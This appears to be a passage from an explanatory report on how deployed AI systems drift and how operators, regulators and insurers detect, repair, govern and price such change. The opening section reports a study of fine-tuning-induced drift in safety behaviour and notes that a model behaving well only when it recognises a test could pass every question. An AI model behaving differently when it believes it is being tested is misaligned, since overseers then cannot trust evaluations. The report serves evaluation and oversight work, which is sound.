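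Very little reasoning was needed to hide the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% level, the change was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. Bad reasoning led into a good answer in under 2% of replies, so Qwen apparently wasn't reasoning its way to bad answers and then concealing them. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that its original safety training can take effect again when it reasons. Reasoning also brings every version closer to a perfect score, leaving less room for differences, but that could not explain a 30-point gap.

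The explanation is not settled, but a test run with reasoning on is still evidence only about that setting. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and suppliers have changed the amount of reasoning in their own products.

The test can also miss small changes. With 30 questions, the smallest change it could detect was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points with reasoning off or in Llama. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Changes in very low rates take far more data to detect. Kaplan calculates that a tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to tell a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Averaging across many topics can also hide a change. In a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not move beyond the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18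 points.

Kaplan deliberately caused this drift in two small models, and did not test suppliers' updates or larger models. Most levels of harmful training were tested with only one training run. The results with reasoning on came from different server sessions, and an unchanged model's score could vary by up to 3 points between sessions. Those results also excluded replies that ran out of space, and a later experiment suggests that this hid some of the drift. The questions looked like test questions, so a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass all of them.

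### Is an API still serving the same model?

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way for customers of a hosted model to check whether it has changed at all. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the reply. The customer sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of these probabilities. They fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the supplier's chips process each request together with other people's.

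The customer therefore collects, say, ten replies now and ten later, averages each token's log probability in each set, and calculates the mean absolute difference between the averages. To judge whether the difference is due to chance, the customer repeatedly shuffles all 20 replies into two random groups. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the original sets, the model has probably changed.

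The team tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models and compared it with two other methods, one that uses algebra questions and one that compares longer replies. AUC measures how well a method separates altered models from unaltered ones.

| Method | AUC | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024 | $0.14 |
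| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Longer replies | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

They also checked 189 real API services every hour for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes a year per tracked model at the provider Fireworks, and 0.8 at Chutes.

Only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the others, using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and stop the alternation. The researchers find these prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get different replies.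 They tried the method on 131 services, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that use only the text of replies. The method needs a low temperature, so it would probably lose much of its sensitivity on Anthropic's newest API, which no longer accepts that setting.

Both methods detect change, not harm. A supplier that moves a model to different chips may trigger an alarm without making any answer worse. An alarm is a good reason to rerun the original assessment. A long period without alarms is some evidence that the model has stayed the same, but not that the world around it has.

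Information from the supplier is a poor substitute. OpenAI's older API attaches a code called a system fingerprint to each reply, to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. Even the steadiest pinned version returned 37 different codes, and the unpinned name gpt-4.1 returned 223. OpenAI does not say publicly exactly what the code covers, so customers cannot tell whether a new code means a new model or only a different server. The code is therefore useless as proof of a model's identity, but these results do not show that the models' behaviour changed.

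Companies that resell access to models may also swap them on purpose to save money. This is harder to prove because honest resellers use different settings from one another. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for open models, which the tester can run privately for comparison. The tester measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, then adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch looks typical overall. This removes most of the effect of a reseller's settings. If too many replies still look very surprising, that suggests another model wrote some of them.

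With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. But with typical user settings, it never detected one version of the advertised model's predecessor, a substitute a reseller might well choose. *KBF* (2026) instead uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, and found that 7 of 28 resold services did not match the model they advertised.

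### What gets in the way of monitoring

These methods depend on somebody collecting the right data. To find out what prevents this, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six categories, most of which have little to do with error rates.

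| Category | What the lender might measure |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Errors and calibration |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available and fast |
| Human factors | How often loan officers overrule the model |
| Security | Attempts to manipulate the model |
| Compliance | Whether its decisions follow lending law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether whole neighbourhoods lose access to credit |

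Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected them. User surveys are a weak remedy, since one participant expected most users to ignore them and only unhappy ones to reply.

On functionality, participants complained that they lacked high-quality ground-truth labels and that teams had not always established a baseline before launch. Without a baseline, an operator cannot calculate any of the comparisons in this section, from the stability index to Kaplan's differences. Logs are another obstacle because an agent's work may pass through a model supplier, a search tool and several company databases, each of which keeps separate records. Some staff also use AI services through personal accounts, for which their employer has no records.

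Cost affects every category, and organisations struggle to hire people who know what to measure. The report collects opinions and does not measure how common each obstacle is, so it cannot show which one operators should tackle first.

Privacy is the hardest obstacle to overcome by spending more. Logs often contain personal data that a company may not share without consent, and the times and details of activity can identify someone even without a name. Summaries protect people better but leave out detail that an investigator needs. The lender has to keep each application until it learns the outcome, a year or more later. If it deletes the records sooner, it loses the only data that would show the effect of the layoffs.

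## What must be done when a deployed system changes?

How an operator should respond to drift depends on the cause. Leest and colleagues point out that a change in the population may call for retraining or recalibrating the model, while a fault in the data pipeline calls for repairing the pipeline. The size of a fault is a poor guide to its urgency. A failure that blanks out a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model's accuracy, while a short delay in updating one important input can do serious damage.

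### Repairs and what they can break

| Response | What it repairs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Mend the data source | Wrong or missing inputs | A model already retrained on the faulty data |
| Recalibrate | Probabilities that are too high or too low | Cut-offs set for the old probabilities |
| Retrain | Ranking and probabilities | Any answer that used to be right |
| Roll back | A change by the supplier or operator | Improvements made since then |
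| Pin a version | Unannounced changes to the weights | Nothing at first, but the version ages and expires |
| Use a simpler fallback | Dependence on the failing model | Speed, and accuracy on ordinary cases |
| Withdraw the system | All of its errors | Whatever people relied on it for |

Recalibration usually needs less data than other repairs to a model because it estimates only one or two numbers. If about one loan in ten defaults, 1,000 loans are enough to estimate the shift α to within about 0.2. But this shift doesn't change the order of the borrowers, so it cannot help a model that no longer ranks them well. Banks also use "overlays", which are manual adjustments to a model's output.

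Correct probabilities can also disrupt the decisions that depend on them. In the earlier example of a recession, recalibration raised the predicted risks of 5%, 10% and 20% to about 11%, 21% and 38%. If the lender still accepts only applicants whose predicted risk is 10% or less, it now rejects all 300 of them. That may be the right decision if such loans lose money at current interest rates, but the lender's managers should make it deliberately.

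A single correction can also make predictions worse for people whose risk has not changed. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 4% risk of default for salaried applicants and 22% for self-employed ones, and then layoffs double the salaried risk to 8%. If 90% of applicants are salaried, the average risk rises from 5.8% to 9.4%. The lender sets α to 0.56, which makes the average prediction correct again. But the model now predicts 6.8% for salaried applicants, which is still too low, and 33% for self-employed applicants, which is one and a half times their true risk. A separate correction for each group would work better, provided the lender knew which groups to separate.

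Retraining can restore the ranking too, but it needs many recent cases with known outcomes. After a sudden change, the lender would have to wait a year or more for those cases, and it would still have no outcomes for the applicants it rejected. Retraining can also worsen behaviour that nobody meant to change. For example, Kaplan's Llama model refused fewer harmful requests after training on correct medical advice.

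Rollback works well when somebody has changed the system and the old version still exists, as with GPT-4o in April 2025. It does not help when the world has changed, and it can fail when the data have changed. Suppose retraining the lender's income formula compensated for a data company's mistake, and the lender now wants to undo the retraining. Restoring the original weights works if the company has corrected the mistake. Otherwise, the formula will underestimate income again. If an agent keeps notes, the operator must restore earlier copies of both the notes and the weights.

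Pinning a version prevents only one kind of change, updates by the supplier, and doesn't fix existing problems. It mainly helps by letting the customer choose when to switch. During the supplier's notice period, the customer can run the old and new versions on the same cases, which is impossible once the supplier has shut down the old one.

A fallback may be an older model, a short list of rules or a person. Suppose loan officers could judge self-employed applicants with an error rate of 6%, compared with the model's 10%. Using loan officers would save an average of $20 in errors per application, so the switch would be worthwhile only if each review cost less than $20. A system can also be withdrawn, as when the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in 2020. Withdrawal is safest where staff can still do the work unaided, but the Polish colonoscopy study gives some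 reason to doubt that they always can.

### Four ways to update a credit model

Every repair takes resources, so an operator also has to decide how often to make one. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared four policies on 1,347,681 loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, a fifth of which ended in default. Their model combined many decision trees and used ten inputs, including income, debts and credit score. They trained it on loans from before 2010 and tested each policy on every year from 2010 to 2018.

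The static policy never updated the model. The second policy recalibrated it every year using isotonic regression, which adjusts predicted probabilities to fit the previous year's default rates and can use any curve that never falls. The third retrained the model every year on the previous three years of data.

The fourth policy acted only when drift reached a threshold. It compared each year's inputs with those of recent years and calculated a drift score, giving equal weight to numerical inputs and to categories such as home ownership. The response depended on the score:

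- Up to 0.029, do nothing.
- Between 0.029 and 0.053, recalibrate if the probabilities have become inaccurate.
- Above 0.053, retrain, and also recalibrate if either the probabilities or the ranking has become poor.

Over nine years, this rule led to one retraining and two recalibrations. Rahman and Tabassum counted each retraining as five units and each recalibration as one. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates. Volatility is the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error.

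| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy cost 73% less than yearly retraining and achieved about three-fifths of yearly retraining's gain in AUC over the static model. It achieved less than a third of the gain in calibration, and yearly recalibration alone improved calibration more at a lower cost. The triggered policy's cost of 12 units is odd, because one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7. The other 5 units are probably for the initial training, which the static model also needed but which isn't included in its cost of 0.

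Rahman and Tabassum put more weight on stability, since a bank may need new approvals each time its scores move. The evidence that the triggered policy is steadier than yearly retraining is weak, because their 95% intervals for volatility overlap almost entirely (0.026 to 0.069 and 0.028 to 0.066, respectively). Even these intervals are doubtful, because the static model's measured volatility of 0.032 lies outside its own interval of 0.033 to 0.078. The method drew years at random, which broke up their order, and neighbouring years tend to resemble each other more than random pairs do. The volatility measure also counts a sudden improvement as instability. When the researchers counted only the years in which performance got worse, yearly retraining was slightly steadier than the triggered policy.

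The triggered policy was also chosen with hindsight. The researchers took the candidate thresholds from the drift scores of the same nine years on which they tested the policy, and they picked the final pair after comparing 23 policies. A lender in 2010 could not have done this. It also could not have recalibrated at the start of each year on the previous year's loans, because many of those loans would not yet have had time to default.

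Yearly recalibration made the model's performance less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that the flexible curve followed short-term noise. But the data average more than 100,000 loans a year, so noise is a weak explanation for the later years. The delay between fitting the curve and using it may matter more, because a curve fitted to last year's default rate will be wrong whenever the rate changes again.

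The rule does nothing when the drift score is low, even if the latest outcomes show that the model is failing. At the invented lender, layoffs that left the application forms looking the same would therefore never trigger a repair. An operator could fix this by investigating poor results even when the drift score is low.

It is also unclear how much of the gain from retraining came from newer data. The first model was trained on only two and a half years of loans, during a financial crisis, and may simply have needed more data. Shoeibi and colleagues trained their first models on 107,843 loans and gained little from retraining.

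The cost units don't include the cost of the model's errors. If the lender pays $12,000 for each retraining, a unit is worth $2,400, and the triggered policy saves 33 units in total, or $8,800 a year. At $500 an error, yearly retraining would be cheaper if it prevented at least 18 more errors a year than the triggered policy. With 10,000 applications a year, that would lower the error rate by 0.18 percentage points. A lender with far fewer applications might reach the opposite conclusion.

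### Change control

Change control is a software team's routine for deciding who may alter a system, what tests a change must pass and how to undo it. For an AI system, the routine must also cover changes that nobody on the team made.

The first step is to name a person as the system's owner, who receives the alarms and has the authority to switch the system off. Other departments tell the owner about plans that could affect the model, such as the lender's campaign for freelancers. For a hosted model, the owner also reads the supplier's release notes and retirement notices.

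The owner keeps a dated record of every version. A version includes the weights or the supplier's model name, the system prompt, the settings, the filters and the state of any database or memory. If errors rise in the second week of May, the owner can look up what changed shortly before. The owner can also use the record to work out which test results still apply.

Thresholds work best when people set them before seeing the results, because a bad result is tempting to explain away. The lender could agree to investigate if the overall error rate exceeds 3.5% and to reject any new version that errs on more than 3% of all applicants or 12% of self-employed ones. The replacement model described earlier, which made 290 errors a year, would meet the first release limit, with an overall error rate of 2.9%, but not the second, because it errs on 20% of self-employed applicants.

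Before releasing a new version, the lender runs it and the old one on the same applications. It needs past cases with known outcomes to measure accuracy, but it can use current applications to list every decision that would change, and the list is available the same day. If most of the changed decisions concern freelancers, loan officers can examine those files without waiting for anyone to default.

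Staged release, also called canary release, means giving a new version to a few users first. Suppose a new version doubles the lender's error rate from 2.8% to 5.6%. Releasing it to everyone would cause about 23 extra errors in a month, costing $11,700, while releasing it to 5% of applicants would cause about one. But a month at 5% covers only 42 applications, too few to reveal the problem even if the outcomes were known immediately. A small first stage therefore protects the lender against crashes and gross faults, but the lender still needs the comparison on past cases to catch subtler ones.

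The last element is a way to return to the previous model. The lender has to keep the old weights, the software that runs them and inputs in the format the model requires, and it should practise switching back before it has to. A customer of a hosted model may be unable to return to the old model after its retirement date, so it needs a different supplier or a manual process in reserve.

### Which rules apply now?

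Law and official guidance cover parts of this routine. Few of the rules that deal directly with drift are binding yet.

| Rule | Mainly concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US approval of significant device changes | Makers of medical devices | Binding |
| US guidance on plans for device changes | Makers of AI devices | Optional, but a maker must follow a plan it uses |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Providers and users of such systems | Enacted, but postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
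| US guidance on banks' models | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Not enforceable |
| US framework on banks' generative AI | Bank examiners | Guidance |
| State bulletins on insurers' AI | Insurers | Guidance on existing law |
| Colorado's regulation | Insurers | Binding |
| Connecticut's testing rules | Insurers | Proposed |

### Plans for changing a medical device

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This suits a device that changes every few years, but a model that needs regular retraining could require a new application each time.

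A predetermined change control plan avoids this by letting the FDA review future changes in advance. The agency first issued final guidance on such plans in December 2024. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is a later version, dated August 2025. For example, a company that sells software for marking possible polyps during a colonoscopy could use a plan if it expects hospitals to buy new cameras.

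1. The company describes the planned modification, which is to retrain the model on images from new cameras.
2. It sets out the method. This covers how it will collect the images, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, and what score the new version must reach.
3. It assesses the impact. Retraining might help with new cameras but miss more polyps on old ones, so the company explains how its tests would detect that.
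4. It includes the plan in its application for the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The guidance covers all three main routes to market, from clearance of devices similar to existing ones to full approval of the riskiest.
5. When the cameras arrive, the company follows the plan. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, the company keeps the old version or returns to the ordinary procedure.

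The plan cannot cover every change. The device has to keep its intended use, so the company could not use the plan to turn its polyp detector into a tool that diagnoses another disease. The company also has to foresee the change. A plan for new cameras would not help if doctors began to rely on the detector's markings and searched less carefully.

Few manufacturers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers, since companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans.

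The figure may be low partly because the final guidance did not exist for nearly two of the three years, and because some makers did not plan to change their models. Still, most recently authorised AI devices in the US have no agreed fast route for a significant update, so a maker that discovers drift may have to choose between submitting a new application and leaving the model as it is.

The plans also vary in how much they disclose. The researchers found a list of modifications for 90% of them, a method for 83%, an arrangement for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They worked from FDA databases, so some plans may contain elements that don't appear in the public record. Among devices with a notification arrangement, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, which doctors could easily overlook if they had already read the instructions. Only 33% used a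 message in the device's own interface.

A change plan covers updates by the maker, but drift can begin without an update. In September 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked for ways to detect, assess and mitigate changes in the performance of AI devices in real use, including devices with generative AI. The comment period ended on December 1, 2025. The request imposed no duties, and it suggests that the agency had not settled on a method of its own.

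### Monitoring and modification under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of "high-risk" systems, which include those used to score individuals' credit. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the system's risks. The provider uses these data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. It must decide what to measure before selling the system, because the required technical documentation includes a monitoring plan.

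Much of the necessary data belongs to the organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers. They have to monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A provider that finds its system no longer meets the requirements must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

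The Act treats a system as legally new and requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This exemption works much like the FDA's change plans.

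Suppose the invented lender operated in the EU and had built its own model. It would need a new assessment if it started using the model to screen job applicants, because that would change the model's purpose, but not if it changed only the system's typeface. Retraining is harder to classify, because the lender has to show either that it planned the change or that the new weights do not affect compliance. A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

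Drift in an untouched model fits this definition badly. If freelancers rise from 10% to 40% of applicants, nobody has modified the system, so the rules on modification do not require a new assessment. The lender would have to discover the higher error rate through its monitoring and correct it. How well the Act protects against this kind of drift therefore depends on how good the monitoring plan is.

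These duties do not yet apply in practice. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, there are no requirements to monitor a system against. Most systems already in use on the relevant date will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that launched a model in early 2027 and never significantly changed its design could avoid the monitoring duty, even if its applicants changed a great deal.

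### Guidance for US banks

In 2011, long before the current interest in AI, the Federal Reserve issued detailed guidance to American banks on model risk. This guidance, SR 11-7, called for a review of each model at least once a year. Three federal agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps many of the older ideas and leaves their application largely to each bank.

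The new guidance recommends that banks normally validate a model before first using it, then monitor whether it still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. They should compare its outputs with real outcomes. If performance moves outside the limits a bank has set, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The agencies also ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get the model changed. Banks should also monitor models they buy from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

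Validation follows no fixed timetable, and its frequency depends on the model and its purpose. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told community banks that they did not have to validate models every year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

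The agencies say the guidance is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices that result from managing model risk poorly. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it is almost certainly not aimed at a lender with 10,000 applications a year, unless that lender depends unusually heavily on complex models.

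The guidance covers ordinary predictive models but not simple rule-based software. The agencies also excluded generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would therefore cover the lender's screening model but not a language-model agent doing the same work, though the agent has more ways to change after launch. The Federal Reserve expects banks to choose suitable controls for such systems themselves. In April 2026 the agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

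The OCC has since advised its examiners on the excluded systems in *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4. The title is the US government's new term for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, including performance monitoring, testing and the risks of relying on vendors. Under the framework, controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however technically sophisticated the system is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

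This approach suits drift, because a small change in an agent's behaviour matters more if the agent can act without anyone's approval. But the framework does not oblige banks to do anything, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) advises that it does not establish supervisory expectations for them. A bank may still want to prepare answers to the questions its examiners are likely to ask.

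### Rules on insurers' own AI

Insurers also use models to decide whom to cover, what to charge and which claims to pay. In the United States, state regulators oversee insurers and coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that each state could issue as its own. It lists "model drift" among the things insurers should assess.

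According to JD Supra, Connecticut was the third state to adopt the bulletin, after Alaska and New Hampshire. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) expects insurers to have a written programme for managing their AI systems and certify compliance every year. In its announcement, the Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) describes the bulletin as guidelines and lists the kinds of documents it may request when it investigates a company. An insurer that breaks the underlying insurance laws can face penalties, whether or not an AI system made the decision. Colorado adopted a regulation, which is a stronger instrument.

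Documents about how an insurer manages its models do not show how well the models work today. Regulators have begun to look more closely, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners is widening a trial programme for evaluating insurers' use of AI.

A Connecticut proposal would require insurers to keep testing the AI they use to accept customers and handle claims, as Rodriguez (2026) reported on December 4 in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. Insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by an AI system, which matters most for agents that can approve or refuse claims by themselves. Until the state adopts the proposal, its insurers remain under the 2024 bulletin.

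## How can an insurer price a risk that changes during the policy?

An operator that cannot prevent drift can pay a premium to an insurer, which then covers specified losses during the policy period, usually a year. The insurer first underwrites the risk, which means deciding whether to accept it, at what price and on what terms. For an AI system, most of the evidence for that decision describes the system as it was before the policy began.

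### The price of the lender's errors

An insurer starts from the expected loss, the average cost over many similar years. For the invented lender, 10,000 applications, an error rate of 2.8% and a cost of $500 an error give $140,000 a year. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a pricing formula for AI agents that begins with the same three figures:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin).

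Severity is the cost of an error, and exposure is the number of applications. The adjustments reflect the system's design, the industry and the danger of many claims at once. With a 20% margin and no adjustments, the lender would pay $175,000.

Suppose the error rate rises to 5.2% halfway through the year. In a second case, the lender detects the rise through monitoring and fixes the fault within a month.

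| Error rate during the year | Expected loss | Left from a $175,000 premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% throughout | $140,000 | $35,000 |
| 5.2% for the second half | $200,000 | −$25,000 |
| 5.2% for one month | $150,000 | $25,000 |

Monitoring saves $50,000 only in a year when such a rise occurs. If that happens one year in five, the average saving is $10,000 a year, so a monitor that costs $12,000, including the hours staff spend on false alarms, does not pay for itself. Detection within a month is also optimistic for a change such as the layoffs, which shows up only when borrowers default.

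The example also leaves out rare large losses. A 1% yearly chance of a $5 million court judgment for rejected applicants would add $50,000 to the expected loss. An insurer with ten such policies would see one judgment every ten years on average, so it could learn little about this risk from its own claims records.

The lender would be unlikely to buy this policy. Without drift, its yearly errors vary by chance by only about 33 either way, so it would be paying $175,000 to get roughly $140,000 back. A policy with a deductible, the part of the loss that the lender bears itself, makes more sense. With a deductible of $160,000, the insurer pays almost nothing in a normal year and about $40,000 if the higher error rate lasts six months. Its expected payment is roughly $40,000 times the chance of such a rise, which is $4,000 if the chance is one in ten and $12,000 if it is three in ten. The price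 therefore depends almost entirely on the rate of drift, which the insurer knows least about.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces to six the traditional criteria for whether insurers can cover a risk. Losses should happen by chance and independently of one another, and insurers should be able to estimate their probability and size. The largest possible loss should have a limit, the premium should suit both sides, and the policyholder should not cause the loss on purpose.

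Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* (2024) argues that losses from drift are insurable. Its example is a fraud detector whose error rate rises from 10% in tests to 20% in one month of use, which doubles the fraud its user has to pay for. An insurer can compare the model's past performance with an agreed threshold, estimate how often the model will fall short, and calculate a premium. The article counts the loss as chance because it defines drift as unanticipated, but the lender chose to run its advertising campaign and could have foreseen a slow rise in freelance work. The article's list of requirements also omits independence, which is the hardest of the six for AI to meet.

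### What the lender knows, and what it does once insured

Adverse selection occurs when the customers most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy. Suppose half of all lenders have a one in ten chance of the six-month rise and half have a five in ten chance. Their expected claims are $4,000 and $20,000, but the insurer cannot tell the two groups apart, so it charges everyone $12,000 plus its margin. The lower-risk lenders decline, and the insurer loses about $8,000 on each of the others.

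Trout and colleagues consider this danger high for AI agents, because two systems that look alike on a questionnaire can have very different safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The results varied widely, although the models were similar in age and ability. An insurer can learn more about an applicant's safeguards by testing the applicant's own system. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes this approach and links the losses that a contract has to price to the agent's observed behaviour, its setting and its customers' exposure.

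Moral hazard arises after the sale, when the policyholder takes less care because the insurer will pay. If the lender knows its applicants are about to change, a $12,000 monitor that prevents $50,000 of losses is worth buying without insurance. If the insurer pays for every error, the monitor saves the lender nothing. If the lender bears 20% of each loss, the monitor saves it only $10,000, so the lender must bear at least 24% to recover the monitor's cost.

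*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists such cost-sharing among insurers' usual remedies, along with monitoring and experience rating, which bases the premium on past claims. It also reports the legal scholars Abraham and Schwarcz's objection that a deductible is more an absence of insurance than a cure for moral hazard. Experience rating works slowly for the lender because the insurer may have to renew the policy before this year's bad loans default.

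### One update, a hundred claims

Insurers can cover losses much larger than any one premium because losses usually happen to different customers at different times. Accumulation is the danger that one cause produces many losses at once.

If an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 5% chance of a one-unit loss, its expected total loss is 5 units whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total typically differs from 5, is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 2.2 units. If one shared model update causes either all of the losses or none, the standard deviation is 100 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 21.8 units.

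| | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance that the total exceeds 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | 5 | 2.2 | Under 0.01% |
| One shared cause | 5 | 21.8 | 5% |

An insurer with 15 units of money available would almost never run out if claims were independent. If claims had a shared cause, it would face a bill of 100 units once every 20 years on average, and selling more policies would not reduce that risk. With 10,000 policies, the standard deviation falls from 44% of the expected total to 4% if claims are independent, but stays at 436% if they share a cause.

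Real portfolios lie between these extremes. If the correlation between any two policies' losses is ρ, the standard deviation for n policies is

√(n × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

For 100 policies and a correlation of only 0.1, that is 7.2 units, more than three times the independent figure.

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of the models that businesses deploy, so a faulty update or the retirement of a popular version could affect many policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who distinguishes one customer's very large loss, which insurers may be able to absorb, from a supplier's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Ordinary economic change can also cause correlated losses. An insurer that covered 100 lenders' models during a recession would receive claims from most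 of them, even if every lender had built its own model.

According to Trout and colleagues, the danger from suppliers is reduced because each supplier runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup with another supplier. A backup helps in an outage, when the model has visibly stopped. It is less useful when the model keeps answering but slightly worse than before, because the customer has no reason to switch. An insurer can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but the reinsurer may already bear the same supplier's risk through other companies.

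### Contract terms for a changing system

Insurers have several terms that deal with change, and each creates something to argue about.

| Term | What it does about drift | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before cover | Lets the insurer price drift that has begun | Who at the lender knew |
| Notice of material changes | Lets the insurer reprice or withdraw | Whether a gradual change counts |
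| Conditions on version and monitoring | Keep the system close to the one the insurer assessed | Whether a breach affected the loss |
| Performance trigger | Pays when measured errors cross a line | Whose figures count, and when the loss began |
| Adjustable premium | Moves the price with use or risk | Which data set the price |
| Limits and exclusions | Cap or remove the insurer's worst losses | What caused the loss, and how many losses there were |

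#### Disclosure and notice

English and American law differ on several of these terms, and American insurance law varies by state. The UK Parliament's *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business seeking cover to disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a prudent insurer to ask more. The Act treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, and the company ought to know what a reasonable search would reveal. If one of the lender's analysts has noticed a rise in defaults but told nobody senior, the lender may still have to disclose it. A manager who suspects drift and deliberately avoids checking counts as knowing about it. Counsel Stack's *New York § 3105* concerns statements an applicant makes to obtain cover, so an insurer in New York has more reason to ask about drift directly.

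Disclosure before cover begins does not address drift that starts later. According to Smith's *The effect of subsequent increases of risk on contracts of insurance*, it is well established in English law that a later increase in risk does not change what the insurer owes. Insurance Law Monthly's *Policy terms affecting increase of risk* explains that a change in the nature of the risk, however, does release the insurer. More freelancers among the lender's applicants would only increase the risk, so the insurer would still have to pay. Using the model to screen job applicants would probably be a new risk. Replacing the model with a later version could be either an increased risk or a new one.

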